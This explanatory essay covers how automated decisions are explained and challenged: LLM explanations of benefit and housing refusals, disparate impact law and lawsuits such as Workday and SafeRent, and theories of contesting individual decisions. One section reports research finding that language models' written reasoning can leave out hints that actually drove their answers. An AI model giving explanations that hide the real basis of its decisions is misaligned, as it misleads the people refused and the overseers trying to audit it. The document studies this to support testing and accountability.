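In rule-based decisions, either of two factors can often trigger the same penalty. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home it could live in, and either fact alone bars admission. A language model, Gemma-4-12B, was given the rules and the application and produced the explanation that the family's assets were too high. The explanation is true and cites the right regulation. But if the family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, it will still be refused because of the home.

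On the measures above, the explanation has perfect sufficiency, because the family is still refused when the tester keeps only the excess assets and removes the other problem. But its comprehensiveness is zero, because the family is also refused when the tester removes only the excess assets. A tester who checked only whether the stated reason was a real one would give the explanation full marks and miss this failure.

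Arunkumar proposes a different check, called recourse validity. An explanation passes if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision without changing what the person is asking for. When several reasons each justify a refusal, an explanation passes only if it includes at least one fact from each reason. Citing a single reason is enough if all the reasons share a fact, because changing that fact can remove them all.

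The study applied this check to 141,750 explanations from 20 language models. The refusals they explained came from seven sets of rules: four for access to computer systems and three for US food assistance, public housing and student aid. Since the rules are exact, a program could work out every reason for each refusal and which combinations of facts would reverse it. In six of the seven sets, at least 95% of refusals with several independent reasons could not be reversed by addressing any single correct reason. In the seventh, the reasons shared a fact, so addressing one was always enough.

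The models' success fell as the number of independent reasons grew:

| Independent reasons for refusal | Smaller open models | Open models with reasoning switched on | Leading commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 76% | 84% |

When a refusal had several reasons, 37% of the explanations that stated at least one complete, correct reason would still have left the person refused. For these refusals, knowing whether an explanation gave a true reason did not help predict whether it would work, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For refusals with only one reason, the score was 0.93 among the smaller models.

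An organisation that uses a second language model to check its letters could miss the problem. Arunkumar asked three models whether the reasons in an explanation were correct, and they rated 84% to 89% of them highly. These ratings had little relation to whether the explanations would work. When GPT-6 Luna judged instead whether changing the cited facts would get the request approved, its ratings separated good explanations from bad ones almost perfectly, with a score of 0.97. A weaker model scored only 0.67 on the same question.

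Telling the models to name every rule behind the refusal raised the success rate by 14 to 61 percentage points in every open model that had started below 90%. Telling them to explain what the person should change had almost no effect on the three models tested. The most reliable approach with those three was to have the decision software work out all the reasons and the language model put them into words.

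These percentages do not show how often real applicants get useless explanations, because Arunkumar simplified the rules, sampled from every possible combination of facts, including rare ones, and used another language model to extract the facts each explanation cited. The check is also lenient. An explanation passes if any change to those facts would make the request succeed, even a change it does not suggest. When three smaller models gave specific advice and Arunkumar applied it exactly, the request succeeded only 17% to 21% of the time. In the three benefit systems, 45% to 86% of the refusals with several reasons rested on something the applicant could not change, such as citizenship, so those applicants could not succeed at all.

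The lender faces the same problem if it uses fixed rules as well as a score. Its notice can list four true reasons, the most the CFPB considers useful, and a fifth can still block the next application. Before sending the notice, the lender can change the listed facts to acceptable values and rerun the application. If the application is still refused, the lender should tell the applicant that other reasons also apply.

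### Reasons that a language model gives for its own decision

In the housing example, the rules made the decision and the language model only described it. When a language model screens job applications itself, there are no written rules to compare its reasons with, so the employer has to compare those reasons with the model's behaviour.

Researchers usually test this by adding something to the input that should not matter, such as a hint pointing to a particular answer. If the answer changes to match the hint, the hint influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which Arunkumar cites, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that models' reasoning can leave out hints the models had used. Arunkumar's review also covers Matton and colleagues (2025), who found that the considerations in a model's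 explanation can differ from those that influence its answer, and Nguyen and colleagues (2026), who found that most explanations written by language models are not sufficient to support the model's own output.

Such an omission matters in hiring because the missing factor could be one that the employer is forbidden to use, or would be ashamed to use. A rejection that cites "limited leadership experience" looks proper, and the stated reason may be true, but reading it more carefully will not reveal whether another factor decided the outcome.

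The employer can test whether a particular factor influences the recommendation by changing that factor. Suppose it adds a two-year career break to copies of 200 old applications, and the recommendation differs between the original and the copy in 24 cases. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the employer also runs the unchanged applications a second time, and 8 recommendations change by chance. The career break therefore seems to have affected about 16 recommendations. If the written reasons mention the break in only 5 of the 24 cases, they omit it in the other 19, and chance would account for about 8 of those. In the remaining 11 or so, the break probably made a difference and the reasons omitted it.

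Somebody has to decide what counts as a mention of a career break, since "limited recent experience" might be an honest description of one or a way of avoiding the subject. The employer also cannot tell from one pair of runs which 11 applications were affected, though running each version many times would narrow it down. The test covers only career breaks, so the employer has to repeat it for every other influence it is worried about.

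## Using test results and explanations in a discrimination claim

An employer whose system marks applicants down for a career break may also be violating discrimination law, because women take more career breaks than men. US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex, while disparate impact means disproportionately harming a protected group through a rule that looks neutral, regardless of intent. Claims about automated decision systems usually allege disparate impact, because few developers give a model the applicant's race and a refused applicant rarely has evidence of anyone's motives.

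### The stages of a claim

In *Algorithmic Accountability*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues trace the order of proof to Supreme Court cases of the 1970s under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. The claimant must first show that a particular practice disadvantages a protected group more than others. The employer must then show that the practice is "consistent with business necessity". If the employer does so, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused to use an equally valid practice that discriminated less. In 2015 the Supreme Court also upheld disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, with a similar order of proof.

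| Stage | Who must prove it | What test results can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparity | Claimant | Approval and error rates for each group | Why the rates differ |
| Practice responsible | Claimant | Little, unless the tester can change the inputs or switch the system off | Which feature, rule or label produces the gap |
| Business necessity | Organisation | That the system predicts its label | Whether the label is legitimate, and whether the features penalise qualified people |
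| Less harmful alternative | Claimant | That another model performs as well with a smaller gap | How to find such a model |

### Measuring the disparity

Suppose the lender's 10,000 past borrowers belong to two ethnic groups, and a refused applicant from group 2 sues under a law that allows disparate impact claims. These are model A's results for each group.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
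| Borrowers | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Borrowers who repaid | 6,500 | 1,500 |
| Refused by model A | 1,700 | 700 |
| Refused, but repaid | 640 | 360 |
| Approval rate | 78.75% | 65% |
| False refusal rate | 9.8% | 24% |
| Accuracy | 86.5% | 74% |

Many US organisations start with the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted in 1978 for employment tests. Under the rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. Lenders sometimes use it as a rough screen. Model A's ratio is 65 / 78.75, or 0.83, so the lender passes. The lender would have failed if the model had refused another 41 applicants in group 2.

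The gap can be harmful even when the lender passes the test. A borrower in group 2 who would have repaid is nearly two and a half times as likely to be refused as one in group 1. The ratio looks mild because it compares approvals, which are common in both groups. Even if the lender counted only people who repaid, the ratio would be 76 / 90.2, or 0.84, which still passes.

The 1978 guidelines also allow smaller differences to count if they are both statistically and practically significant. Model A's refusal rates differ by 13.75 percentage points. The 95% margin on that difference is 1.96 × √(0.2125 × 0.7875 / 8,000 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 2,000), or about 2.3 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

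The overall accuracy of 84% also doesn't show that model A is less accurate in group 2 than approving everyone would be. Model A is right about 74% of that group, while approving everyone would have been right 75% of the time. The lender can respond that model A is still more profitable, because a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns. In group 2, the lender earns 1,140 − 4 × 160 = 500 units with model A and would lose 500 by approving everyone.

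The parties may also disagree about which rates should be equal. *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* (Cofone, 2025) lists several definitions of fairness, including equal approval rates, equal chances for people who qualify, and equally reliable predictions for each group. No model can satisfy all the definitions at once. Claimants usually start with approval rates because they can calculate these without knowing who would have repaid.

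Testers need to know which group each person belongs to. Outside mortgage lending, US lenders generally may not ask applicants their race, so testers often estimate it from surnames and addresses. Errors in those estimates can make the measured gap between groups larger or smaller than the real one.

### Whether outcome statistics are enough

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that people can detect discrimination from statistics about a model's outcomes, without understanding how the model works. The lender's figures support this, because they show the gap without anyone looking inside model A. A perfectly faithful explanation of the model would have listed only postcodes and gaps in employment, and an auditor would still have to count the outcomes for each group to see whom those features harm.

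A real case also supports Krishnan's position. Upstart, a company that uses AI to decide on student loans, appointed a civil rights law firm to monitor its model. According to *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, a civil rights coalition's defence of disparate impact law, the firm found that the model did not use proxies for race but still approved Black applicants at lower rates. A check for proxies alone would have missed this disparity.

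Outcome statistics can also miss discrimination. Suppose a lender deducts points from everyone in one ethnic group, whose members happen to have higher incomes, and the two effects cancel out. Approval rates are equal, yet the lender is treating people differently because of their ethnicity. Comparing false refusal rates might expose this if the lender has reliable outcomes for both groups. A more direct check is to change the recorded ethnicity on each application and run the model again, but this requires experimenting on the model rather than only counting its past decisions.

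Choosing a statistic also requires knowing what the model predicts. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the harm to Black patients without an explanation of the health algorithm's individual scores, but they needed to know that its developers had trained it to predict health care costs.

Krishnan is therefore largely right about detecting disparate impact, provided the tester has group data and a sound measure of which outcome each person deserved. A claimant who has detected a disparity still has to get through the remaining stages of the claim.

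### Tracing the disparity to a practice

The table does not show which part of model A produces the gap. To find out, the lender could repeat its postcode swap and count the refusals in each group. Suppose refusals in group 2 fall from 700 to 590 and those in group 1 rise from 1,700 to 1,760. The gap in refusal rates shrinks from 13.75 points to 7.5, so postcode accounts for a little under half of the original gap. The rest comes from other features, such as gaps in employment, or from interactions between features.

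A US claim against SafeRent Solutions, a company that scores prospective tenants, shows why the cause of a disparity matters. Mary Louis, a Black woman with 16 years of perfect rent payments, was refused a flat because of her SafeRent score. According to *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*, the scoring ignored the value of her housing voucher, although housing authorities pay about 73% of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord. Black and Hispanic people hold a disproportionate share of vouchers. Group statistics could have shown that they received lower scores, but identifying the mistake and its remedy required knowing how the score was built. SafeRent settled for almost $2.3 million, so no court ruled on whether it had discriminated. It also agreed that outside experts approved by the plaintiffs would validate its future scoring systems.

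Under Title VII, a claimant who shows that the elements of a decision process cannot be separated may challenge the whole process as one practice. Opacity therefore does not always defeat a claimant at this stage, and an employer that argues its model's elements cannot be separated may help the claimant.

### Accuracy as a defence

The lender will probably defend model A by arguing that it predicts default. This argument is serious because avoiding bad loans is a legitimate aim, and a lender forced to drop useful information might refuse more people who would have repaid, or charge everyone more to cover its losses. Bartlett and colleagues observe that many people assume an accurate model is lawful for this reason.

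In 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed a rule close to this view. A lender could defeat a claim by showing that its model's inputs did not substitute for membership of a protected group and that the model was "predictive of risk or other valid objective". HUD changed these provisions in its 2020 final rule, which a federal court blocked before it took effect.

Prediction alone is a weak standard because a protected trait can itself be predictive. In the lender's records, 25% of group 2 defaulted, compared with 18.75% of group 1. A model that refused people for belonging to group 2, or for having a feature that stands in for group 2, would pick out defaulters better than chance. HUD's proposal tried to exclude such stand-ins, but many features are partly a stand-in and partly a genuine sign of risk, and an accuracy score does not separate the two.

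Bartlett and colleagues find a stricter standard in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977). A prison wanted guards who were strong enough for the job, but it had no direct measure of strength, so it set a minimum height and weight. The Supreme Court accepted that strength could be a business necessity but rejected the height and weight rules, because the prison had no evidence of how they related to the strength the job required. The rules risked excluding women who were strong enough. Courts have treated redlining, the refusal to lend in minority neighbourhoods, similarly. A correlation between neighbourhood and credit risk does not justify redlining, because the practice penalises residents who would repay.

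### Testing the features behind the accuracy

Bartlett and colleagues turn this reasoning into a statistical check called the input accountability test. For each feature x and legitimate target y, the tester fits

x = α + βy + ε

where βy is the part of the feature that varies with the target and ε is what remains. The feature fails if ε is still correlated with the protected group. When the target is simply whether someone repaid, this roughly means comparing people who repaid with others who repaid, and defaulters with other defaulters.

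Suppose model A counts some postcodes as high-risk.

| Share living in high-risk postcodes | Group 1 | Group 2 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who repaid | 10% | 40% | 15.6% |
| Borrowers who defaulted | 20% | 50% | 27.5% |

Postcode predicts default. About 31% of borrowers in high-risk postcodes defaulted, compared with 18% elsewhere. But among borrowers who repaid, those in group 2 were four times as likely to live in a high-risk postcode. Postcode is still strongly associated with ethnicity after allowing for repayment, so it fails the test.

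A feature can pass even if it leads to more refusals in one group. If, in both groups, 15% of those who repaid and 50% of those who defaulted had low incomes, income would pass. Low income would still be slightly more common in group 2, at 24% against 22%, because more of that group defaulted. Bartlett and colleagues accept this disparity because it follows from the legitimate target.

With a very large dataset, even a trivial correlation can be statistically significant, so someone has to decide how much correlation matters. Features that each pass the test may still identify a group when the model combines them. The tester also needs the full list of features and people's values for them, which an ordinary accuracy report does not contain.

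Most importantly, the choice of target must be justified. Cofone argues that accuracy is always relative to the outcome the developers chose, and that this outcome can carry the bias they are trying to remove. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, gives the example of an employer that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background tend to live further from work, they will be late more often, even if they do the job better in other ways. The employer could have a model that predicts lateness perfectly and still have no good answer to a discrimination claim.

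Zuiderveen Borgesius also describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applicants and trained it on the school's past admissions decisions. The program reproduced the staff's bias against women and people with an immigrant background. If the school had tested the program against those decisions, the program's biased choices would have counted as accurate.

### Proposing a less harmful alternative

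If the lender persuades the court that model A is a business necessity, the claimant can point to model B. It refuses 1,820 people in group 1 and 580 in group 2, for approval rates of 77.25% and 71%, which raises the ratio between them from 0.83 to 0.92. Model B has the same four overall counts as model A, so it is equally accurate and earns the lender the same 4,600 units.

The claimant can rely almost entirely on test results here. They have to show that model B serves the lender equally well and does less harm, but they don't have to explain why it is fairer. The claimant should still ask for model B's false refusal rates by group, since closer approval rates do not guarantee closer error rates.

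Equally accurate models can decide differently about the same people. This is called predictive multiplicity, and it makes it more likely that such an alternative exists. A claimant will find it harder to identify one, because claimants usually have neither the training data nor the means to build a rival model. An explanation can help narrow the search. Once the lender's developers know that postcode causes much of the gap, they can try training without it, although other features may carry some of the same information.

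Model B also leads to 120 more refusals in group 1 than model A. Someone in that group might object that the lender chose the model by looking at ethnicity. Bartlett and colleagues think some corrections aimed at outcomes are unlikely to be legally valid, which is one reason they prefer to test the inputs. The lender has a stronger answer if it can show that model B relies on income and debt, which bear directly on repayment, than if it can only say that the group totals look better.

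The dispute is harder to resolve when the fairer model is slightly less accurate. Upstart's monitor identified changes that would have reduced racial disparities, but Upstart declined to make them because they would have lowered the model's performance. The monitor considered the drop "so small as to not be meaningful" in practice and believed that a court would require the change. No court decided the question. A lender should express the loss in money as well as accuracy. If an alternative would reduce its earnings from 4,600 units to 4,550, the parties can argue about whether a loss of about 1% makes the alternative less valid.

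Some apparent losses of accuracy come from measuring the wrong outcome. A health system that stopped treating cost as a measure of illness would predict cost less well and illness better. Cofone concludes that there can be no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy, because whether one exists depends on which outcome people decide to measure. This argument is persuasive when the label is biased, but it does not help a lender whose label is sound and whose fairer models approve more defaulters.

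### When the organisation cannot explain its system

EU law treats opacity differently. Its equality directives require a claimant to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The employer or lender must then prove that there was none. If a neutral-looking rule disadvantages a protected group, the organisation can justify it by showing that the aim is legitimate and the means are appropriate and necessary.

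In the *Danfoss* case of 1989, a Danish employer paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage, then added individual supplements based on criteria such as flexibility and training. Men earned 6.85% more than women on average, but employees could not tell how the criteria had affected their own pay. The European Court of Justice held that when a pay system totally lacks transparency, a woman need only show that women earn less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees. The employer must then prove that its system does not discriminate.

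By analogy with *Danfoss*, a claimant against the lender could present the refusal rates for the two groups and point out that nobody outside the lender can follow model A. The lender would then have to show which criteria it used and why they were justified. The model's 84% accuracy would be relevant to that justification but would not make the system transparent. *Danfoss* concerned pay, however, and a court might decide that the ruling does not apply to a lender that publishes some of its model's criteria.

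A job applicant rarely has statistics about everyone else who applied. Galina Meister, a software developer of Russian origin, applied twice for a job at a German company that matched her qualifications, and was rejected both times without an interview. The company would not tell her whether it had hired someone else, or on what grounds. In *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that EU law gave her no right to that information, but that a national court could treat a complete refusal to disclose it as one of the facts that point to discrimination, alongside others such as her evident qualifications.

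These rulings leave EU claimants with less access to documents than US claimants, who can use discovery, the court process for obtaining evidence from the other side. However, an EU employer's failure to disclose information can count against it. US law has no equivalent general rule that an opaque system shifts the burden of proof. Grozdanovski, writing in the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2025, examines newer EU rights to explanations and finds that none guarantees automatic disclosure. The EU has gone further on pay, with a 2023 directive that puts the burden of proof on employers that fail to meet its transparency duties. Member states had to implement it by June 2026.

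### The evidence in the Workday case

The leading US case on automated hiring, *Mobley v. Workday*, shows how hard it can be for a claimant to obtain evidence, even with discovery. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used its tools. Dayton's BIN 1340 reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026) that, according to the plaintiffs, Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces and so may reproduce past bias. They also suggest that the mention of Morehouse College on Mobley's CV could have indicated his race. Workday denies this and says its tools assess only job qualifications.

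The court rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let claims of disparate impact proceed. In May 2025 it provisionally approved a collective action for older applicants, which more than 15,000 people have joined. HR Dive reported that Judge Rita Lin ruled in March 2026 that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that she refused Workday an immediate appeal in July. In June she had also let claims under California law continue, along with a claim that the software inferred disability from signs such as medical leave.

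On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments, which concern the first two stages of a claim. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined the collective.

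Workday adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. These reports cannot show whether the feature changed anyone's chances, because most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway. Comparing the two groups of employers is a sensible way to look for an effect, but it requires selection rates by age for both groups, adjusted for differences in their jobs and applicants.

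Workday told HR Dive in June that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they "do not harm protected groups". The plaintiffs had asked for the data from its bias tests, but a magistrate judge refused on 29 May. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that lawyer-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the tests to give legal advice. Mentioning the tests in a public fact sheet did not waive that protection. The judge also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, which Workday had no legal right to obtain on demand, but ordered it to produce records about its own workforce.

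The ruling may encourage companies to test for bias, since they can do so without creating evidence against themselves. It also prevents outsiders from checking public assurances based on those tests, so buyers should give such assurances little weight. The court will hear both sides on the class and collective actions on 9 March 2027. It has not decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

### The Eightfold case

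A lawsuit against Eightfold AI could give applicants information they would need for a discrimination claim, although it does not allege discrimination. Eightfold scores job candidates from 0 to 5. Erin Kistler and others sued it in California in January 2026. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports their claim that Eightfold compiled personal data without the disclosures and consent that the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires. The Act also lets people see and dispute the reports that consumer reporting agencies hold on them.

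Eightfold replies that it is not such an agency, because employers use its software internally to analyse information that applicants provide, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). In April, it asked the court to dismiss the case. The case was still undecided in August, when Flanagan's *When You Can't Explain a Rejection, You Own the Risk* (2026) described the plaintiffs' complaint that applicants do not know what is in their files. If the plaintiffs win, applicants could check their files for mistakes, but a file alone would not show how each item affected the score or how applicants in other groups fared.

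### New York City's bias audits

Employers in New York City may have to produce group statistics even if no one sues them. Since July 2023, the city has enforced a law requiring employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates the rate at which each group is selected, or scores above the median, and divides it by the highest group's rate.

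A published audit of a hiring tool with model A's results would show a ratio of 0.83. It would not show that the tool rejected qualified people in group 2 more than twice as often, because the law does not require auditors to measure who was qualified. The required categories are sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit would not address Mobley's claims about age and disability. The law also sets no minimum ratio. The audits are useful for spotting large gaps, but a published audit does not establish that a tool is fair.

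Enforcement has also been poor. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective" in December 2025, citing misdirected complaints and superficial reviews of published audits. The city agency responsible has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. But the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and Flanagan points out that an employer may fall outside it by keeping a recruiter formally in charge, even if the recruiter always follows the tool's score.

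### Changes to the US rules in 2025 and 2026

The federal government has retreated from disparate impact enforcement. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 told agencies to give such cases low priority. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) also reports a June 2026 federal memo arguing that disparate impact enforcement contradicts Title VII. But Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, and neither document repeals it. Private claimants such as Mobley can still sue.

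Credit claims are more exposed because the CFPB proposed in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from Regulation B, and the resulting rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Someone refused credit since then may have to rely on state law or, for a home loan, on the Fair Housing Act. State enforcement can be substantial. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by Massachusetts that its AI disadvantaged Black and Hispanic borrowers. The state also faulted Earnest for failing to test its models for disparate impact, and the company agreed to start testing them.

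Several states have passed their own laws. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions where it has a discriminatory effect. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's xAI challenged the act as compelled speech, and the US Justice Department joined the case. According to *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*, a judge halted enforcement in April. The state replaced the act in May, before it was due to take effect.

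Since 1 October 2026, a new Connecticut law has barred employers from defending a discrimination claim by saying that an automated tool produced the decision. The state's human rights commission may consider evidence of anti-bias testing, but such evidence does not guarantee protection. From October 2027, employers must also disclose the tool's purpose, the kinds of data it uses and how it assesses people.

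## Challenging a decision about one person

Group statistics can show that a system harms one group more than another, but the woman the lender refused may have no such complaint. She thinks the lender made a mistake about her, and she wants it corrected.

### Why a test score cannot settle one case

The lender could give a woman whose application it refused three accurate figures. Model A is correct for 84% of borrowers and for 58% of the people it refuses. If it put her risk of default at 35%, the lender could add that 350 of the 1,000 past borrowers rated between 20% and 50% defaulted, so refusing people in that range is right 35% of the time. All three figures come from the same test, but each is based on a different group of people, and none would change if the lender had confused her file with a stranger's.

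A refusal can be correct under the lender's policy even if the applicant would have repaid. A default costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns, so it refuses everyone whose risk of default is above 20%. Most people with the applicant's score repay, so she probably would have too, but if her risk really is 35%, the refusal still follows from that policy.

Freiesleben and colleagues build a theory of how to challenge automated decisions on this distinction. Applied to the lender, it compares three possible decisions:

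- With perfect foresight, the lender would refuse her only if she were going to default.
- With the true facts about her, x, and the true share of people with those facts who default, p(x), it would refuse her if p(x) > 20%.
- In practice, it refuses her if p̂(x̃) > 20%, where x̃ is the information in its file and p̂ is the model's estimate.

Under this theory, the refusal is normatively contestable if the applicant would have repaid, and epistemically contestable if p(x) is 20% or less. Both standards are the lender's own, so she only has to persuade the lender that it misapplied its 20% threshold to her or missed something about her, not that the threshold is too strict. This helps because people settle most such disputes by negotiation rather than in court. The theory deliberately leaves out ethical objections, such as a complaint that the lender should not use postcodes.

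### Contestation and recourse

Contestation means challenging a decision as wrong in order to have it corrected, while recourse means changing one's own circumstances to obtain a different decision. For example, a rejected loan applicant who contests the decision maintains that she already qualifies, while one who seeks recourse accepts that the lender judged her correctly and asks what to do before she applies again.

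Advice about recourse can make it harder to contest a decision. "Pay off £4,000 of your debts" is useful to someone who owes the money, but if the debt belongs to a stranger with the same name, the advice presents the lender's mistake as fact. Freiesleben and colleagues note that research on explanations has concentrated on recourse. They suggest one reason is that organisations have little incentive to provide evidence against their own decisions.

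### What common explanations can prove

A loan applicant usually judges an explanation by common sense. She expects similar people to get similar decisions, a higher income to help, and certain facts to be enough for an approval. If the explanation conflicts with one of these expectations, she may conclude that the lender got her case wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that this conclusion usually doesn't follow, even when her expectation is correct. They distinguish four levels of error, ranked by how strongly each supports reversing the decision.

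| Level | What the applicant has shown | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would have repaid | Facts the lender overlooked |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true facts do not justify refusal at the lender's threshold | Wrong data, or disagreement among equally good models |
| "Somewhere" contestability | The lender decides wrongly about some applicant like her | A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with common sense |
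| "Somewhere" inaccuracy | The model misjudges the risk of some applicant like her | A LIME explanation that conflicts with common sense |

The two lower levels are weak grounds because almost every model is wrong about somebody.

Their example from a German credit dataset shows the problem. A model refused a loan of 1,344 marks but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME, which fits a simple formula around one applicant, also found that asking for more money improved the result. Any applicant would find that absurd, and it is good evidence of a fault in the model. But the person may still have been a bad risk at either amount. (The model was also a poor one. It was 68% accurate on data where approving everyone would have been right 70% of the time.)

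Suppose a lender wants to approve every applicant whose true chance of repaying is 0.5 or above, but its faulty model approves those between 0.25 and 0.75. The model refuses a woman at 0.2, and her counterfactual, the most similar applicant it would approve, is just above 0.25. She objects that two such similar people should get the same decision. She is right, but both should be refused, so the model's mistake is approving the other applicant.

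The same model's estimates fall as x rises above 0.5. A LIME explanation for a man at 0.6 would therefore show that better prospects lower his score. The model is inaccurate in this respect, but it correctly approves him and everyone with a similar x.

Anchors, which are rules sufficient for a decision, can support a stronger challenge than the table suggests. If an applicant meets a condition that justifies approval, refusing her was wrong, whatever happened to anyone else. In Freiesleben and colleagues' counterexample, the person falls just outside the condition. A real applicant would have difficulty proving that the condition is always enough. For example, heavy debts can outweigh a high salary.

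### Disagreement among equally good models

Suppose the lender repeats its whole development process 100 times, each time making different but reasonable choices. The resulting models perform about equally well, but 70 refuse the woman and 30 approve her.

Freiesleben and colleagues show that the chance of a wrong decision about her is at least the smaller of the two shares:

chance of error ≥ min(70/100, 30/100) = 30%

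Of the 100 models in the pool, 30 approve the applicant and 70 refuse her. The 30 are wrong if the facts about her justify a refusal, and the 70 are wrong if they justify an approval. Nobody knows which is the case, but a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

This result depends on two assumptions. The lender's model must be a random pick from the pool, so the bound fails if the lender has a good reason to think its model is better than the others. The data in her file must also be correct, because otherwise all 100 models would use the same wrong data. The 100 models are only a sample of those the process could produce, so the estimate has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. It is also slightly too low on average.

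The 30% describes the process of picking a model, before anyone knows what the chosen model will decide, and is not the probability that this refusal is wrong. Once the lender's model has refused her, her facts either justify the refusal or they don't, and she cannot learn which from a count of models. If all 100 models refused her, the bound would be zero, but they could still all be wrong, for instance because they were trained on the same misleading label.

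The lender should therefore report the predicted risks as well as the count. If all 100 predictions lie between 18% and 22%, she is a borderline case and a small change in any model could reverse the decision. If they range from 5% to 60%, the lender's data reveal little about people like her, which is a better reason for someone to examine her circumstances directly. Freiesleben and colleagues also want the lender to choose the pool without looking at the person's features, so that it cannot select models that support its decision.

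If 70% of a lender's equally good models refuse an applicant and 30% approve her, the disagreement is a good reason for a human review, and it weakens any claim that the data required the refusal. Some count such disagreement among the kinds of evidence that can warrant a reversal. That seems too strong in this case, since the lender can reply that most of the models still refuse her.

### Wrong data and overlooked facts

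An applicant has a simpler argument when the lender used wrong data, because she can accept the lender's model and use it to challenge the decision. Suppose the lender recorded her income as £24,000 when it is £42,000, and rerunning model A with the correct figure lowers her predicted risk from 35% to 16%. The lender would have to reject its own model's prediction to maintain the refusal. If her risk had fallen only to 24%, the lender would still need to correct the error, but the refusal would stand.

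A loan applicant who argues that wrong data affected the lender's decision needs to see the data the lender used, including anything it bought or collected without asking her. She also needs to know what the model would have decided with the right data. Freiesleben and colleagues propose what-if access, which would let her submit a limited number of altered applications and see the results.

Sometimes a loan applicant's file is correct but leaves out something important. A year's gap in employment may count against her even though she spent it finishing a degree and then started a secure job. Freiesleben and colleagues call such missing information overruling evidence. They defend its use with the principle of total evidence, the philosophical rule that beliefs should rest on all available evidence. They also offer a proof that using more features never increases the expected number of wrong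 decisions, provided the lender knows the true probabilities.

That proof works for a threshold of 50% but not for the lender's. Suppose 1,000 applicants each appear to have a 10% risk. If the lender approves them all, 100 default and it earns 900 − 4 × 100 = 500 units. New evidence then shows that 200 of them have a 30% risk and the other 800 a 5% risk. The lender refuses the 200, of whom 140 would have repaid, and approves the 800, of whom 40 default. It now makes 180 wrong decisions instead of 100, but it earns 760 − 4 × 40 = 600 units. The extra evidence improves the result by the lender's measure of cost, which is enough to support the principle.

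The applicant has to argue herself that the new fact matters, because model A has no input for it. The lender has reason to be cautious, since people volunteer the facts that help them and leave out the others. It can ask for documents and follow up, but that requires a person with the time and authority to do so.

### Automated decisions under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to contest some automated decisions. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the conditions in Article 22, which covers only decisions that software makes on its own and that change a person's legal rights or affect them about as seriously. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly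 consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

A lender cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve every score without looking at it. European data protection authorities require meaningful human involvement, "not a token review". Article 22 can also apply to the agency that produces the score. In December 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, the German credit bureau in the case, had argued that it only supplied scores and the lenders made the decisions.

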